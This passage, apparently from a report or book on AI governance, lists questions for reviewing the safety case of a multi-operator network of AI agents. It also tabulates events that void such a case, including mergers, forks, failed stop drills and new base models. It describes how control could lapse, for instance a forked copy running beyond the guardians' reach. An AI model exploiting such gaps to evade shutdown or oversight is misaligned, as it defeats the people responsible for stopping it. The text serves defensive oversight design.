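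4. Which challenges did the authors consider and reject? An empty list suggests that they didn't look.
5. Which claim is weakest, and what remains of the argument without it?
6. Who owns each operator, who publishes the software, and whose machines does it run on? The answers should come from contracts and inspections as well as the ledger.
7. What do the operators share? Include models, cloud companies, training data, scanning tools and insurers.
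8. Did anyone test the agents together, with the budget and patience of a real attacker?
9. Does any claim depend on the absence of past disasters? If so, calculate 3/*n*.
10. When was the last unannounced stop, how long did the decision take, and which agents kept running?
11. Who pays if the safety case is wrong, and who can refuse to approve it without losing money?

A bad answer to the first question should stop the review until the authors rewrite the claim. Bad answers to the other questions may still allow a narrower approval. For example, a reviewer who finds good evidence about voting but none about copying could approve the network only for models that are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

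Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that reviewers finish by writing down how they understand the system, what they think of the argument, and whether they would allow the system to operate. The statement should also list the doubts that remain and explain why they are acceptable. If the approval later proves to be a mistake, investigators can see whether the reviewers knew about the problem.

### Events that should void the case

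An approved safety case describes the network as it was on a particular day, so its authors should list in advance the events that would void it. Operators who are already earning money from the network will be tempted to decide that a change is unimportant.

| Event | Why the old argument no longer holds | What the operators should do until a new case is ready |
|---|---|---|
| A new base model | Tests of the old model's abilities, goals and shared errors may not apply to the new one | Keep using the old model |
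| Merged operators | Fewer separate parties may be able to change, block or stop the network | Suspend all votes except those that restrict the agents |
| A large fork | The votes of those who leave no longer count, and a copy now runs where the guardians can't stop it | Suspend votes in the same way, and test what the copy can do |
| A failed stop drill or a successful red team | A claim in the tree is false | Withdraw the agents' most dangerous tools and permissions |

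A merger can matter even when the main voting claim remains true. If the largest operator bought two of the next four, it would have 35% of the votes. Changing the system would still take 28 parties, down from 30, but the merged operator could block every change on its own, including the suspension of a dangerous model.

A fork can weaken the argument more. Suppose 30 of the small operators leave with their tokens to start their own network. The ten largest remaining operators would then have just over two-thirds of the votes, enough to change what everyone else runs, without having bought any tokens. The limit that triggers a review should be well below 30 departures, so that the review begins while the claim is still true.

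Gradual improvement needs a limit too. In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for one year of expected gains from better tools and prompts, and for further training with about a tenth of the original training compute. Once a developer uses up these margins, it has to write a new safety case.

Hawkins notes that the people responsible for a system may have to restrict or even halt it while they work out whether a change has undermined the safety argument. In the example network, the permission check could enforce this: the ledger would grant permission only to models with a valid safety case, and an outside reviewer could withdraw a model's approval without a vote. Hospitals would need a manual procedure or another supplier ready in case a model's approval is withdrawn. Otherwise, the operators would be under great pressure to keep an invalid case in force.
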